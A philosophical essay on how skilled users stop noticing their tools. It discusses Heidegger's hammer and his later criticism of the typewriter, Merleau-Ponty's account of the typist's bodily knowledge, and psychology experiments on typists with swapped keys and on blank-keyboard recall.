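# Transparency in skilled tool use: Heidegger's hammer, Merleau-Ponty's typist, and agents that operate a keyboard

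## What it means for a tool to become transparent

Philosophers and psychologists call a tool transparent when its user attends to the task and hardly at all to the tool. The idea comes from phenomenology, a twentieth-century philosophical movement whose stock examples are a carpenter's hammer and a blind man's cane. Psychologists have since tested parts of it on typists and on people handling mechanical grabbers. Typing is a convenient place to start because many people type well and a computer can time every keypress.

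A practised typist is copying the sentence "Please leave a note for the night nurse." She reads a little ahead as the letters appear on the screen. If asked what she is doing, she will say that she is copying a message, not that she is pressing N with her right index finger, although she does so three times. Suppose someone now swaps N and V on her keyboard without telling her. She types as usual, and the screen reads "Please leane a vote for the vight vurse." She stops and looks down to find the two keys, and for the next few minutes she has to plan each press of either one. Before the swap, she was no more aware of the keyboard than of her own knuckles, but now she notices it as an object with parts in particular places.

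In *The learning of novel finger movement sequences*, Gordon, Casabona and Soechting (1994) measured how switching two keys affects experienced typists. Midway through a session, they physically switched N with U, O, V or W, after giving warning, and had the typists continue for 140 trials. Before the switch, the hand that typed N started moving while the other hand was still finishing the previous letter. Afterwards that overlap disappeared in most conditions, and the longest hesitation came directly before the moved key. Swapping N with V, which is typed by the same finger of the other hand, disrupted typing less than most of the other swaps. Practice shortened the delays but did not remove them.

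Yamaguchi and Logan (2014), in *Pushing Typists Back on the Learning Curve*, moved a single key for 24 touch typists who averaged 86 words a minute, and chose words that avoided the displaced letter. The typists took an extra 169 milliseconds to press the moved key. This more than doubled the usual interval between keypresses, which is roughly 140 milliseconds at 86 words a minute, counting five characters to a word. They also slowed down on keys that had not moved, by 48 milliseconds on the keystroke just before the moved key and 80 on the one just after, and the slowing was still measurable five letters later. The typists knew exactly where the key was, because they had seen a diagram with its new position marked in red before each block of trials, but they still could not reach it at their usual speed.

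In a second experiment, a new group repeatedly typed the same 18 words, for eight blocks of 72 trials, with one key out of place. The delay at that key shrank by about 100 milliseconds. When Yamaguchi and Logan put the key back, the old keystroke was 20 to 25 milliseconds slow for one block, and then the delay faded. So the typists had begun to learn the new position at the level of the single keystroke, enough to interfere with the old one.

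All of these figures are times. They show that fluent typing depends on each key being where the hand expects it, but we need a description of the experience to know what the typists noticed.

### Starting from experience

Phenomenology is the study of experience from the standpoint of the person who has it. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), who gave the analysis of tools its usual form, started from ordinary experience and tried to uncover the conditions that shape it by examining it closely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* (2011). Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961), who wrote about how people type, started from perception and embodiment for most of his career, according to the encyclopedia's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty*.

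Typing while absorbed in a message is quite different for the typist from typing while staring at the keys, and a theory of transparency has to explain that difference. A list of the keyboard's properties, such as its weight, its layout, and how far each key travels, is the same in both cases, which is why the theory starts with descriptions of the typist's experience instead.

An obvious weakness of the method is that people are poor witnesses to things they were not attending to, and asking a typist whether she notices the keys is likely to make her notice them. This is a reason to use experiments as well as descriptions, and to be careful about how much the descriptions claim. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, ties transparency to skilled and hitch-free use, in which the user loses awareness of the tool as an independent object with its own properties, though not necessarily all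 awareness of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wheeler and Cappuccio have also argued that complete transparency is something of an ideal, because skilled activity is rarely perfectly smooth and a faint awareness of one's own movements never quite goes away. Transparency is therefore better thought of as a matter of degree.

### The body that acts and the body as pictured

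An effector is whatever an agent acts with, such as a typist's finger, the key under it, the cursor on the screen, or a software command that deletes a line. Effectors often work in chains, and the agent can attend to different links. When the N and V keys are swapped, the typist's attention shifts from the message back to the keys. If she has cut her fingertip, it may shift further back, to the finger.

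Much of the theory of tools depends on how people guide their nearest effectors, the parts of their own bodies. The usual explanation is the body schema, a working sense of the body's position and reach that guides movement without being attended to. *What is the body schema?* (de Vignemont, Pitron and Alsmith, 2021) defines it more exactly as a representation of the features of the body that matter for planning and controlling movement, in a form the motor system can use directly. To switch on a light, for example, you need your arm's current position and length, but you don't think about either. In this definition the schema is also "coercive", meaning that a person normally cannot help moving in accordance with it.

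The body image is the body as one perceives or pictures it, for instance as having rather long arms. It can disagree with the body schema. If an experimenter vibrates the tendon of the biceps, people feel the arm stretching, yet de Vignemont and colleagues describe a study in which participants under this illusion still pointed to where the hand really was. Some patients cannot feel a touch on the skin but can point to the place, although deficits in only one of the two are relatively rare, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

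The vocabulary is also unsettled. De Vignemont (2009), in *Body schema and body image*, complained that definitions of the two terms were often unclear and that "body schema" covered a variety of sensorimotor representations. De Preester uses an older definition by Gallagher and Cole, which describes the schema as a system of "preconscious, subpersonal processes" governing posture and movement. The difference between a representation and a set of processes matters a great deal to followers of Merleau-Ponty, because he denied that skilled movement depends on representing where things are. It matters less for interpreting the experiments on tools, which measure changes in movement that either definition allows.

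### Four marks of transparency

Accounts of transparent tools tend to conflate four claims: the user's attention rests on the task (task focus), she cannot fully report how she operates the tool (limited report), she treats the tool as part of her acting body (incorporation), and a disturbance brings the tool back to her notice (breakdown). The typist seems to show all four at once, but each can occur alone, so evidence for one should not be taken as evidence for the rest.

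Task focus is closest to the definition, but it takes more than failing to notice something. A man who has forgotten he is wearing a hat doesn't notice it, but he isn't doing anything with it either. Conversely, a surgeon may attend closely to her scalpel while handling it perfectly. Naeem argues in *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition* that what matters is whether a person's use of a thing depends on attending to it. A novice carpenter has to manage the hammer as well as join the wood, while a skilled one only has to join the wood.

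On this view, someone can even look at a tool and use it transparently at the same time. Naeem's best example is a blind person using a sensory substitution device, which turns a camera's picture into a pattern of touch on the skin. Experienced users stop attending to the touch and instead notice, for example, a chair in their way. If such a user stands in front of a mirror, she perceives the device on her own forehead by using the device itself.

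By Naeem's test, the surgeon's use of the scalpel can still be transparent if she merely happens to be looking at it, but it seems that it cannot be if she steers by the angle of the blade, however good she is. Andrada, in *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition*, would not count her attention against her in either case. Andrada concludes from the example of a classical guitarist who deliberately monitors his movements while performing that attention can belong to skilled use.

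The definition of transparency matters because some philosophers hold that a tool can be part of a person's mind only if it is transparent to her. Players of the video game *Tetris* rotate the falling pieces partly to find out whether they will fit, and on one view this on-screen rotation is itself thinking. Facchin, a critic of the transparency requirement, takes the game as a counterexample because the players are plainly watching the pieces. Naeem replies that finding out how a piece looks when turned is a transparent process, while slotting it into place is a separate, opaque one, but concedes that only further experiments could support this. Facchin would have the stronger argument if transparency simply meant a lack of attention.

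People who type well may still be unable to say where the letters are on a keyboard. Vanderbilt University (2013) described an experiment in which 100 people took a typing test and then had 80 seconds to write the letters in their places on a blank keyboard. They typed 72 words a minute at 94% accuracy, but on average placed only about 15 letters correctly. But a beginner on her first day could not fill in the keyboard either, and the keys are not transparent to her. A typing teacher may be able to recite the whole layout and still type without thinking about it. Being unable to describe a tool is interesting only when the person uses it well, and even then it is evidence about what people know rather than what they attend to.

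The evidence for incorporation comes mostly from tools that lengthen the arm. After people had repeatedly used a long mechanical grabber, they reached with their bare hands as if their arms had grown. Their pointing changed in the same way, although they had never pointed with the grabber. De Vignemont and colleagues take this as a change in a "working" body schema, which readily incorporates tools. They distinguish it from a "protective" schema, which normally does not. Nobody feels pain in a fork that has fallen on the floor, and a cook who guarded her spoon as she guards her hand could not stir boiling soup. People also don't usually feel that a tool is part of them, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

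So incorporation is partial at best, and the grabber result would hold even if the participants had stared at the grabber throughout. It is also unclear whether the finding applies to typing, since a keyboard stays on the desk and doesn't extend anyone's reach. Even a tool that became part of the body could still be noticed, because people can notice their own bodies. Andrada cites the philosopher Iris Young, who described how some women in industrial Western societies experience their own bodies as a burden.

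The swapped keys produce a breakdown. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a writer is absorbed in trouble-free typing until the computer crashes. He then becomes aware of the machine, the office he is working in and the article he is trying to write. But many things that were never transparent tools also get noticed when they fail. People notice the hum of a refrigerator when it stops, even though they weren't using the hum for anything. A sudden return to attention therefore shows that something had been out of attention, but not that anyone was acting through it.

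"Transparent" also has two other meanings that do not apply here. In the philosophy of perception, experience is "transparent" if a person who tries to examine her experience of a red tomato finds only the tomato and its redness. People also call software transparent when they can inspect how it works. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart describe this as seeing into a system, whereas the user of a transparent tool sees through it.

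The typist thinks about an individual key only when something has gone wrong. A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates ordinary software by reading the screen and issuing mouse and keyboard commands. It has no fingers to handle the keys while it attends to something else. If it explicitly names the key for every keystroke, is it always in the position of the typist in her first minutes on a keyboard with N and V swapped, or could the commands become for it what finger movements are for her?

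## How equipment withdraws in use, according to Heidegger

The usual account of transparent tools goes back to a few pages about hammers in Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). Heidegger was asking what it means for anything to be, rather than trying to explain craft skill, and he thought philosophers had distorted the question by starting from objects that somebody stands back and looks at. Sections 15 and 16 start instead from our "dealings" with things, his term for ordinary use. His first example is using the latch to open a door. Nobody has to get into a practical frame of mind first, because people are using things nearly all the time.

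### From the latch to the hammer

Heidegger starts from use and calls whatever we meet in it "equipment". The German word, *Zeug*, is close to "gear" or "stuff". He applies it to things for writing, sewing, transport and measurement, and even to a room, which is equipment for living in. He objects to the view that people meet objects, each with a size, a material and a position, and then attach a value to the useful ones. In his view, this doesn't explain what the "value" is or how an object comes to have it.

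Heidegger says equipment is always "something in-order-to". A pen is for writing, but writing with it requires ink, paper, a table and a lamp. His list continues through furniture, windows and doors to the whole room. He concludes that, strictly speaking, there is no such thing as "an equipment". Single pens exist, but in a world without ink, paper or readers, a pen would be a stick with a metal point. He adds that the whole comes before the parts. A person who walks into a study sees a place to work, and if she notices the lamp, she sees it as part of that place.

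The whole extends beyond the room. A shoemaker needs leather, thread and needles, and the leather comes from the hides of animals that somebody raised. The shoe is for wearing, so the shoemaker cuts it to fit the customer. A factory has no particular customer, so it makes shoes to fit an average foot. Builders put a roof over a railway platform because it rains. Heidegger calls such links "references" or "assignments", and together they form the referential whole.

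The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows one chain from the hammer to hammering, then to fastening something, and then to shelter from bad weather. Every such chain ends in what Heidegger calls a "for-the-sake-of-which", a way for somebody to live. In his glossary, *Some Terminology in Being and Time*, William Blattner gives being a student, a mother or the black sheep of the family as examples, and points out that none of these is a project anyone could complete.

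Heidegger's main example is a hammer. However closely we look at it, we see its shape and colour but not how it handles, which we learn by hammering with it. He argues that the less we stare at the hammer and the more we use it, the better we know it as the thing it is. He calls the kind of being that equipment has "readiness-to-hand", which some translators render as "availableness", and the kind that a mere object with properties has "presence-at-hand".

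According to Heidegger, a ready-to-hand tool must "withdraw" in order to be ready-to-hand "quite authentically". Its user is concerned with the work, the thing she is making. He gives no separate argument for this, but the in-order-to suggests one. If a hammer is essentially for putting up shelves and the like, then a person using it as a hammer is busy with a shelf, so her attention is probably on the shelf. But this doesn't rule out her also attending to the hammer, as a surgeon can attend to her scalpel. Heidegger's claim that the tool must withdraw therefore rests on description, which readers have to check against their own experience with tools.

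### The sight that guides handling

Heidegger says that a kind of sight, which he calls circumspection (*Umsicht*), guides the handling of things, so the carpenter's mind is not blank about the hammer when it withdraws. In everyday German, *Umsicht* means the care of someone who looks around before acting. Heidegger's translators point out that the prefix *um* can mean either "around" or "in order to", so the word also suggests looking around for a way to get something done. A carpenter might not be able to say afterwards what colour her box of nails was, but while working she sees the box as what she needs next, a bent nail as one to throw away, and a knot in the wood as a place to avoid.

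Heidegger also says that action has its own kind of sight and does not merely follow theoretical knowledge, and that observing is itself something people do. While the carpenter is hammering, the hammer is not a theme for her, meaning that her attention does not settle on it. Wheeler adds that she is still aware of the hammering, though only in an indeterminate way.

Section 16 adds some evidence from cases where a tool breaks, goes missing or gets in the way. Its user then notices what it was for, and with that the whole workshop. According to Heidegger, she had these connections in view all along, so she is neither inferring them nor seeing them for the first time. He is surely right that nobody with a broken hammer has to work out what hammers are for, but memory would explain this equally well. What someone recognises after the break is also weak evidence of what she was aware of before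 it.

The carpenter's handling of the hammer is better evidence, because she adjusts her grip and aim as the work changes, and it is hard to see how she could do so with no sense of where the nails are. But something like the body schema could make many of the finer adjustments without her being aware of them. Circumspection plausibly describes how she finds her way around the job, but it is less plausible as an explanation of every movement of her wrist.

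Heidegger says the hammer can stay inconspicuous only if the world around it also stays in the background. The carpenter isn't thinking about the bench or why anyone wanted a shelf. Heidegger sums up everyday life as absorption in the references that link a tool to such things, guided by circumspection and without making those references a theme. Words like "inconspicuous" are negative in form, but he insists that they describe something positive, a way in which the tool is present to the person using it.

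### The same account at a keyboard

Suppose the typist copying "Please leave a note for the night nurse" is a ward clerk. She presses N in order to put an *n* on the screen, and the screen is there so that she can read the sentence. The sentence is an instruction to someone on the day shift, whose note will tell the nurse something about a patient. The clerk types it for the sake of being a good ward clerk, or perhaps just to keep her job. If she unplugs the keyboard, the N key still moves when she presses it, but it no longer types anything. The message doesn't name the nurse because it is for whoever is on duty that night, and in this respect the nurse is like the unknown wearer of a factory shoe.

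A keyboard's layout also depends on who will use it and for what. Polt, in *Heidegger's Typewriter* (2022), describes a German portable typewriter of 1932 whose 44 keys could also produce French accents. The logician W. V. Quine had his 1927 Remington altered to type logical symbols, giving up the question mark and some other characters to make room. Someone who knew nothing about French or logic could measure every key on these machines and still not know what some of them were for.

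The screen is a harder case than the keys because the clerk looks at it the whole time. But she is reading a sentence on it, and she may not know how bright it is or whether one corner is smeared. The glass has withdrawn, leaving her attention on the words, which are her work. The words are also equipment, since they are for telling somebody something. If she starts to wonder whether the day shift will understand them, her concern has moved beyond the words to their readers.

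Heidegger says that how explicit each reference is varies with how a person is absorbed. No single point in the chain from key to nurse divides what is transparent from what is noticed, and the clerk's attention can move along the chain several times in a minute. Circumspection guides the rest of what she does at the desk, such as deleting a doubled letter or reaching around her coffee for the mouse.

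### A hammer that somebody is looking at

Whether a hammer is still ready-to-hand when the carpenter stops and looks at it depends on what Heidegger was describing, and his commentators disagree about that.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took Heidegger to be describing absorbed skill. In a definition that *Availability* quotes, Dreyfus and Mark Wrathall say that an item is available only if it has a place among other equipment, activities and purposes, and lends itself to use easily and without reflection. When the carpenter looks at her hammer, it still has its place among the nails and boards, but she isn't using it unreflectively. If she is checking for a loose head, the hammer is unready-to-hand, meaning that she meets it as equipment that is giving trouble, and if she is only contemplating its shape, it is close to present-at-hand. On this view, whether the hammer is ready-to-hand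 depends on how she is engaged with it at the time.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen objects to Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger. Heidegger clearly denies that our everyday access to things is theoretical. Christensen argues that Dreyfus wrongly takes Heidegger to deny also that a person absorbed in a task is a subject who represents the world at all. Someone could represent a hammer practically, for instance as the thing to pick up next, without having any theory about it. If Christensen is right, Heidegger could accept that the carpenter's attention is on the shelf and still hold that she has the hammer in mind.

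Other commentators, including Blattner, take readiness-to-hand to be the being of equipment, regardless of what its user notices. *Availableness (Zuhandenheit)*, an entry in the *Cambridge Heidegger Lexicon*, defines it as equipment's "way or category of being". The lexicon's *Affordance (Bewandtnis)* explains this in terms of affordances, the opportunities to act that the surroundings offer an agent. Affordances depend partly on the agent's skills and projects, and partly on what the equipment makes possible in its setting. A hammer offers a carpenter a way to drive nails whether she is swinging it, looking at it or having lunch, so on this view it is still ready-to-hand when she looks at it.

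A remark from one of Heidegger's lecture courses supports this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Martin Heidegger* quotes him as saying that a hammer in use can be "too heavy, too light, or just right", but that it makes no sense to say this of a mere object, which only has a weight. A carpenter who tries out a hammer in a shop and finds it too heavy is attending only to the hammer, but she has noticed a fact about it as equipment.

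*Being and Time* also counts platform roofs, street lighting and leather as ready-to-hand, though using a platform roof takes no absorbed skill. Section 17 treats signs as equipment too, and a car's turn signal is useless unless other drivers see it. Dreyfus could reply that the drivers attend through the signal to where the car is about to go. He could also point out that the passage on withdrawal is clearly about what people are concerned with, which would be an odd topic if the passage were defining a category.

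The phrase "quite authentically" suggests a way to reconcile the two. A hammer is still equipment when nobody is using it, but it is most fully equipment while someone is using it well, and that is when it withdraws. On this reading, the sentence about withdrawal describes the best case of readiness-to-hand rather than defining it. A beginner hunting for the N key has a keyboard that is ready-to-hand in the lexicon's sense, since it has its place among screens, letters and readers, but it is not transparent to her. Experiments that time fluent typists can therefore bear on Dreyfus's claims about absorbed skill, but they cannot establish whether keyboards have the being of equipment.

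Graham Harman rejects both interpretations. He argues that the analysis is about all objects, rather than human practice or tools in the ordinary sense, and that to be ready-to-hand is to withdraw from human view altogether. For Harman, the hammer's reality is just as withdrawn when a carpenter swings it as when she stares at it, and no amount of practice could change that.

Harman's theory of objects is bold, but it is difficult to find in Heidegger's text, where Heidegger claims that use lets us encounter the hammer "unveiledly" as what it is. Heidegger also makes a tool's being depend on its references to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he replied to the complaint that he had dissolved the substance of things into a system of relations. Harman's withdrawal is also of little help in understanding typists, because a beginner's keyboard withdraws in this sense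 as much as an expert's.

A hammer and a piece of wood and steel seem to occupy the same place on the bench, and none of these interpretations explains how the two are related. The encyclopedia quotes David Cerbone's complaint that Heidegger never explains how they can coincide without being identical. If an office replaces the keycaps on a keyboard one by one, and later the circuit board and the case, the clerk might reasonably say that she still has the same keyboard, though she no longer has the same lump of plastic. Heidegger concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that nothing could be ready-to-hand unless something were present-at-hand. He doubts that this makes readiness-to-hand less basic than presence-at-hand, but he doesn't say how they are related.

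### Heidegger against the typewriter

Heidegger names pen and ink near the start of his list of equipment, and a typewriter would seem to belong on the list too. His early remarks on the machine are neutral. In 1919–20, according to Polt, he observed that a book has the same content in print or in typescript, and in 1930 he classed the typewriter as writing equipment that is also a machine. By 1935, two years after he joined the Nazi Party, he was using typewriters clattering in a ministry as his example of what the being of a state does not consist in.

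Heidegger gave his full criticism of the typewriter in a 1942–43 lecture course on the early Greek philosopher Parmenides. The passages appear in English as *Martin Heidegger, on the Hand and the Typewriter (1942-43)*. He argues that only a being that has language can have a hand, and that handwriting joins the hand and the word. The typewriter "tears writing from the essential realm of the hand". In his view, it reduces the word to a means of communication, and it hides the writer's handwriting and therefore their character, so that everyone looks the same.

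He allowed one exception, typing up something already written, which would cover the ward clerk if she is copying from a handwritten draft. He relied on this kind of typing himself. From 1938 his brother Fritz spent evenings typing up his manuscripts, making four carbon copies of each. Heidegger probably owned a typewriter too. The portable with the French accents has "M. Heidegger" scratched into the back, and Polt, who bought it on eBay in 2020, believes Heidegger acquired it for his assistant after somebody stole the assistant's own machine from Heidegger's office in 1932.

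The philosopher of technology Don Ihde, whom Polt quotes, finds it obvious that Heidegger never learned to type. Ihde says that a skilled typist's words flow through the keyboard onto the page, and that the pen also had to become transparent when Heidegger was learning to write. Jacques Derrida remarks that typing still uses the fingers, and more of them than writing with a pen does. Luciano Mascaro asks why a typewriter, which strikes the page with little hammers, should be less authentic than the hammer in the workshop.

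Polt replies that Heidegger knew typing could be quick and easy, and that this was part of his complaint. The lectures support Polt. In them, Heidegger calls the typewriter a "signless cloud", meaning that its effect on writing stays hidden because the machine is such a common sight. The English translations of the lectures and of *Being and Time* (1927) both speak of withdrawing, but in *Being and Time* a tool withdraws when it is working at its best, whereas in the lectures the typewriter withdraws "the essential rank of the hand" from people, who do not properly notice the loss. Learning to type would not have changed Heidegger's mind, since a fluent typist has even less occasion to notice the loss.

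Ihde is still right about the phenomenon that *Being and Time* describes. A keyboard can withdraw just as a pen can, and sections 15 and 16 don't rank one above the other, because each has its place among paper, words and readers. Heidegger's later verdict against typing is consistent with this analysis but doesn't follow from it without the extra premise that the word belongs to the hand in a way that typing violates. Derrida's remark about fingers is a good reason to doubt that premise. Polt defends part of it by pointing out that a handwritten page records the writer's movements and a typed page hardly does. That is true, but it concerns what a reader can learn from the page and doesn't show that the typist has a worse relation to her keys than the writer has to his pen.

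The change probably has more to do with Heidegger's thinking about technology than with keyboards. Zimmerman, in *Ontologia instrumentalista*, reports Dreyfus's view that *Being and Time*, whose workshop still resembles a craftsman's, stands ambiguously between an older understanding of craft and a fully technological one. By the early 1940s Heidegger was far more suspicious of the same equipment. Derrida, in *Heidegger's Hand (Geschlecht II)*, traces the hostility further back, to a distrust of writing as such. Heidegger called Socrates the purest thinker of the West and said this was why Socrates wrote nothing. If Derrida is right, Heidegger thought that writing with a pen was already harmful and that the typewriter made the harm worse.

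## What a typist's hands know

Two years after Heidegger complained that the typewriter tears writing from the hand, Merleau-Ponty, in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), credited the hands with knowing how to type. He observes that people can type without being able to say where the letters are on the keyboard, and argues from this that knowing how to type cannot be a matter of knowing where each letter is. He also denies that it is a set of conditioned reflexes, one for each letter, triggered by seeing that letter on the page.

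Merleau-Ponty described the typist's skill as "knowledge in the hands", which is available to her only when she makes the bodily effort and which she cannot put into words apart from that effort. He was rejecting two theories of habit current in his time. Intellectualists thought that a learner works out the formula of a movement and then applies it, so a typist would very quickly consult something like a map of the keys. Mechanists thought that practice links single movements to single stimuli.

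Merleau-Ponty thinks the typist knows where the letters are in the way that she knows where her own limbs are. Someone who wants to touch her knee moves her hand there by the shortest route, without first thinking about where the hand and knee are or what path lies between them. When he sits down at a typewriter, Merleau-Ponty says, a space for movement opens up beneath his hands, and he "plays" in it what he has read. The typist means to produce the word, and her intention governs her fingers without picking out any key as an object at a certain position. He concludes that a person who learns to type takes the space of the keys into the space of her body, and he insists that this is literally true.

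He uses "bodily space" to mean space as a person can act in it. The ward clerk can reach the telephone by stretching her arm further, leaning forward or half standing up, and these count as versions of one action although they use different muscles. Distances on a desk don't capture relations of this kind. On a standard keyboard, N is about four centimetres to the right of V, but a touch typist presses the two keys with the same finger of opposite hands. This may be why Gordon and colleagues' typists coped comparatively well when the two keys changed places.

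Merleau-Ponty moves rather quickly from what typists can say to what guides their fingers. A stored layout could guide a typist's hands even if she can't report it, much as people follow rules of grammar they can't state. He dismisses as "mythological language" the idea that seeing a letter calls up a representation of it, which then calls up a representation of the movement, because he experiences nothing of the sort when he reads and types. But nobody who believes in a hidden layout expects him to experience it. The body schema, as de Vignemont and colleagues define it, is a hidden representation of this kind. So he needs arguments that don't depend on what typists can report, and he has one against reflexes and another against maps.

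### An hour at a strange organ

To argue that skill isn't a set of reflexes, Merleau-Ponty describes an experienced organist who can be ready to perform on an unfamiliar organ after an hour's practice, even if it has more or fewer keyboards than his own and its stops (the knobs that choose which pipes sound) are in different places. He could hardly acquire a new reflex for every key, pedal and stop in that time. He works the pedals, pulls out the stops, and settles into the organ "as one settles into a house", rather than behaving like someone drawing up a plan of it. His years of practice must therefore have taught him a general way of getting from musical effects to movements, which he can fit to whatever instrument is in front of him.

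Merleau-Ponty allows that the organist might exchange his old reflexes for new ones in an hour, but only if each set formed a system and he replaced the whole system at once. In that case, some grasp of the whole instrument would produce his individual reactions, and the explanation would no longer have what made the reflex theory distinctive.

The example is an anecdote from a book on habit. The unfamiliar organ has the same pattern of white and black keys as any other, so most of what the player's fingers have learned still applies. The stops are in different places, but they are labelled. His quick adjustment is therefore weak evidence about whether his finger movements resemble reflexes. Swapping two notes on his own organ would be a better test.

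Yamaguchi and Logan ran a similar test by moving a single key, and their typists adjusted much less gracefully than the organist. Practice shortened the delay at that key, and the old keystroke was briefly slow after the key was put back. Both effects suggest that practice ties particular letters to particular movements, as a mechanist would expect. But the typists also slowed down on keys that had not moved, which is harder for a mechanist to explain because separate reflexes should have been unaffected. The typist seems to have learned both individual keystrokes and how to run them together, so each theory is right about part of her skill.

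Merleau-Ponty also says that a habit can pass from one part of the body to another, because the person has learned a type of solution and not a fixed movement. People can certainly type with a bandaged finger. But Aalto University's *Ten fingers not needed for fast typing* describes a motion-capture study in which fast typists used the same finger for a given letter more consistently than slower typists, and kept their hands in one position instead of moving them over the keyboard. So the flexibility may be real, but fast typists appear to use it less.

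### Reaching for a nose and pointing to it

The argument against maps rests on the case of Schneider, a soldier who suffered a brain injury in the trenches of the First World War. Kelly (2002), in *Merleau-Ponty on the Body*, quotes the main description of his symptoms. When a mosquito stung him, his hand went quickly to the place. When a doctor asked him to point to a part of his body, such as his nose, he could do it only if allowed to take hold of it. If the doctor told him to stop just short of the nose, he could not make the movement at all.

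This is puzzling if people have a single store of knowledge about where things are. Schneider must in some sense have known where his nose was, because he could grasp it, and the same knowledge should have let him point to it. An inability to act on request doesn't explain the problem either, because he could take hold of his nose when asked. Merleau-Ponty infers that there is more than one way of knowing where something is. He thinks that even healthy people can know a place as somewhere to reach for without knowing it as somewhere to point to.

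Merleau-Ponty called the kind of directedness involved in grasping "motor intentionality". Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a thought or an experience is about something, as a belief about a mug is about the mug. He proposed that a skilled movement can also be directed at the mug, without getting this directedness from a thought about where the mug is. Kelly gives skilled typing as one example and treats grasping as the standard case.

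Schneider's case is weak evidence. Merleau-Ponty took it from the published reports of Kurt Goldstein and Adhémar Gelb, who had studied the patient for years. Doctors who saw Schneider in the 1940s disputed parts of their description, and the neurologist Georg Goldenberg, in *Goldstein and Gelb's Case Schn.* (2003), questioned whether the most striking symptoms were genuine. Even if the reports are accurate, Schneider had many other impairments, including the loss of nearly all sexual initiative, so his trouble with pointing is hard to trace to any one missing ability.

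Kelly's defence of the distinction relies on D.F., a better-documented patient studied by the neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale. Carbon monoxide poisoning had left her barely able to recognise simple shapes by sight, yet within weeks she could reach for everyday objects and pick them up accurately. She could also catch a ball or even a short stick.

In one test, Milner and Goodale showed her a disc with a slot in it, set at one of four angles. Her reports of the angle bore little relation to the real one, even when she turned a second slot by hand to match instead of describing it, so her trouble was not just with finding words. When they handed her a card and asked her to put it through the slot, as if posting a letter, she did so without particular difficulty. Video recordings showed her hand beginning to turn the right way as soon as it left its starting position.

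Milner and Goodale explain this by proposing that visual information takes two routes through the brain, one for judgement and one for action. If they are right, D.F.'s case supports the general distinction that Merleau-Ponty drew from Schneider, even if Schneider's symptoms turn out to have been invented. Her case gives less support to the claim that skilled movement needs no representation. Her hand turned to match the slot, so information about the slot's angle was evidently reaching it, and Milner and Goodale's theory describes how it got there.

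Kelly also has an argument that doesn't depend on patients. He adopts the philosopher Gareth Evans's view that pointing at a thing picks it out by its place on an objective map of the world. Kelly argues that grasping doesn't need this, because to pick up a coffee mug he only has to know where it is in relation to him. He also tries to show that grasping tolerates small differences in location that pointing does not, but admits that the terrain there is "muddy".

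Knowing the actual location isn't enough for grasping either. If the mug has been glued to the table, it is exactly where it was, but a person can't lift it without prying it loose. If a rubber ball is there instead, the hand has to take a different shape. A person who reaches for something prepares to deal with the whole object, including its size, shape and apparent weight, which can't be known from its location alone.

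Both points carry over to typing. If the clerk pushes her keyboard five centimetres to the left, every key changes place in the office, but she types as before once her fingers have found their resting position. And she can know where a key is without knowing how far it travels or how hard she has to press it. But somebody who believes in motor representations can accept all of this and say that the clerk's motor system represents where each key is relative to her hands and how it feels to press. Kelly has shown that such a representation would have to be unlike a map and more like a set of instructions for a particular body, but this leaves open whether there is one.

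Kelly tries to close the gap by arguing that motor intentionality has a different logical structure from belief. A person can believe, hope or doubt that the mug is full, and philosophers distinguish these attitudes from the content they share, which is that the mug is full. Kelly holds that this distinction fails for grasping, because nothing is left of how the hand "understands" the mug once its readiness to take hold of it is gone. As partial evidence he cites an experiment by Goodale, Jakobson and Keillor, in which people either grasped an object or mimed grasping one they remembered. When they mimed, they still opened their hands to suit the object's size, but they shaped their grip quite differently. The result counts against the idea that a stored representation produces the whole movement, but a stored representation is still the obvious explanation for how far the hands opened.

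### What typists can say about the keys

Merleau-Ponty offered no evidence that typists cannot say where the letters are, and for decades psychologists seem to have largely assumed it. Liu, Crump and Logan (2010), in *Do You Know Where Your Fingers Have Been?*, tested the claim by asking skilled typists to judge the direction from one letter to another on the keyboard. Some had to imagine the keyboard, some could look at it, and others typed the two letters before answering. Those who imagined the keyboard were slower and made larger errors than both other groups. In a second experiment, typists placed one key in relation to another, and those who imagined the keyboard also made larger errors in distance.

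Unsurprisingly, looking at a keyboard helps. The result from the group that typed the letters first is more interesting, because it suggests that typists can access some of the knowledge they type with by typing and then describing what their hands did.

In *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard* (2013), Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues ran the blank-keyboard test on people who typed six keys a second. According to The Dish's *Keyboard Consciousness* (2013), the typists on average put only 57% of the letters in the right place (about 15), put 22.3% in the wrong place (about six), and left out the rest (about five).

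Those figures are low for a skill that most of the typists had practised for years, but they are well above chance. Someone who placed the 26 letters on the 26 letter keys at random would get one right on average. Of the letters the typists wrote down, about 72% were correct. The test also counts a letter one key out of place as an error, even though the typist knew roughly where it belonged, which is a reason to value the finer measurements of Liu, Crump and Logan.

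The 94% accuracy in typing and the 57% on the blank keyboard also weight letters differently. In ordinary text, E appears perhaps a hundred times as often as Q or Z, so typing accuracy depends mostly on the common letters, while the blank keyboard test counts every letter equally. If typists forget where the rare letters are more often than the common ones, some of the gap comes from the scoring rather than from a difference between the knowledge in their hands and what they can report.

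The blank keyboard and 80-second limit may have made it hard for typists to show what they knew. So Snyder and colleagues also highlighted one key at a time on a picture of a blank keyboard and had typists name the letter. They were right on the first try only about 55% of the time, according to The Dish. Typists who could mime typing on the picture were right just over 65% of the time. Snyder and colleagues also ran a recognition test, and concluded from the three procedures that typists' explicit knowledge of the layout is incomplete and often wrong.

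The improvement from miming is small, but Merleau-Ponty would have predicted it, since he said that the knowledge comes only with bodily effort. It also raises a difficulty for him, because if moving her fingers lets a typist name a letter she could not otherwise name, she can put some of her hands' knowledge into words. And typists who sat still could name more than half of the keys, so they can recall at least some of the layout without using their hands. His sharp division between what the hands know and what a person can say looks more like a difference in how easily she can recall it. He could reply that the typist who mimes is watching what her hands do, as she might watch someone else's, rather than consulting their knowledge. This seems right but doesn't fully remove the difficulty, since she still arrives at the correct letter.

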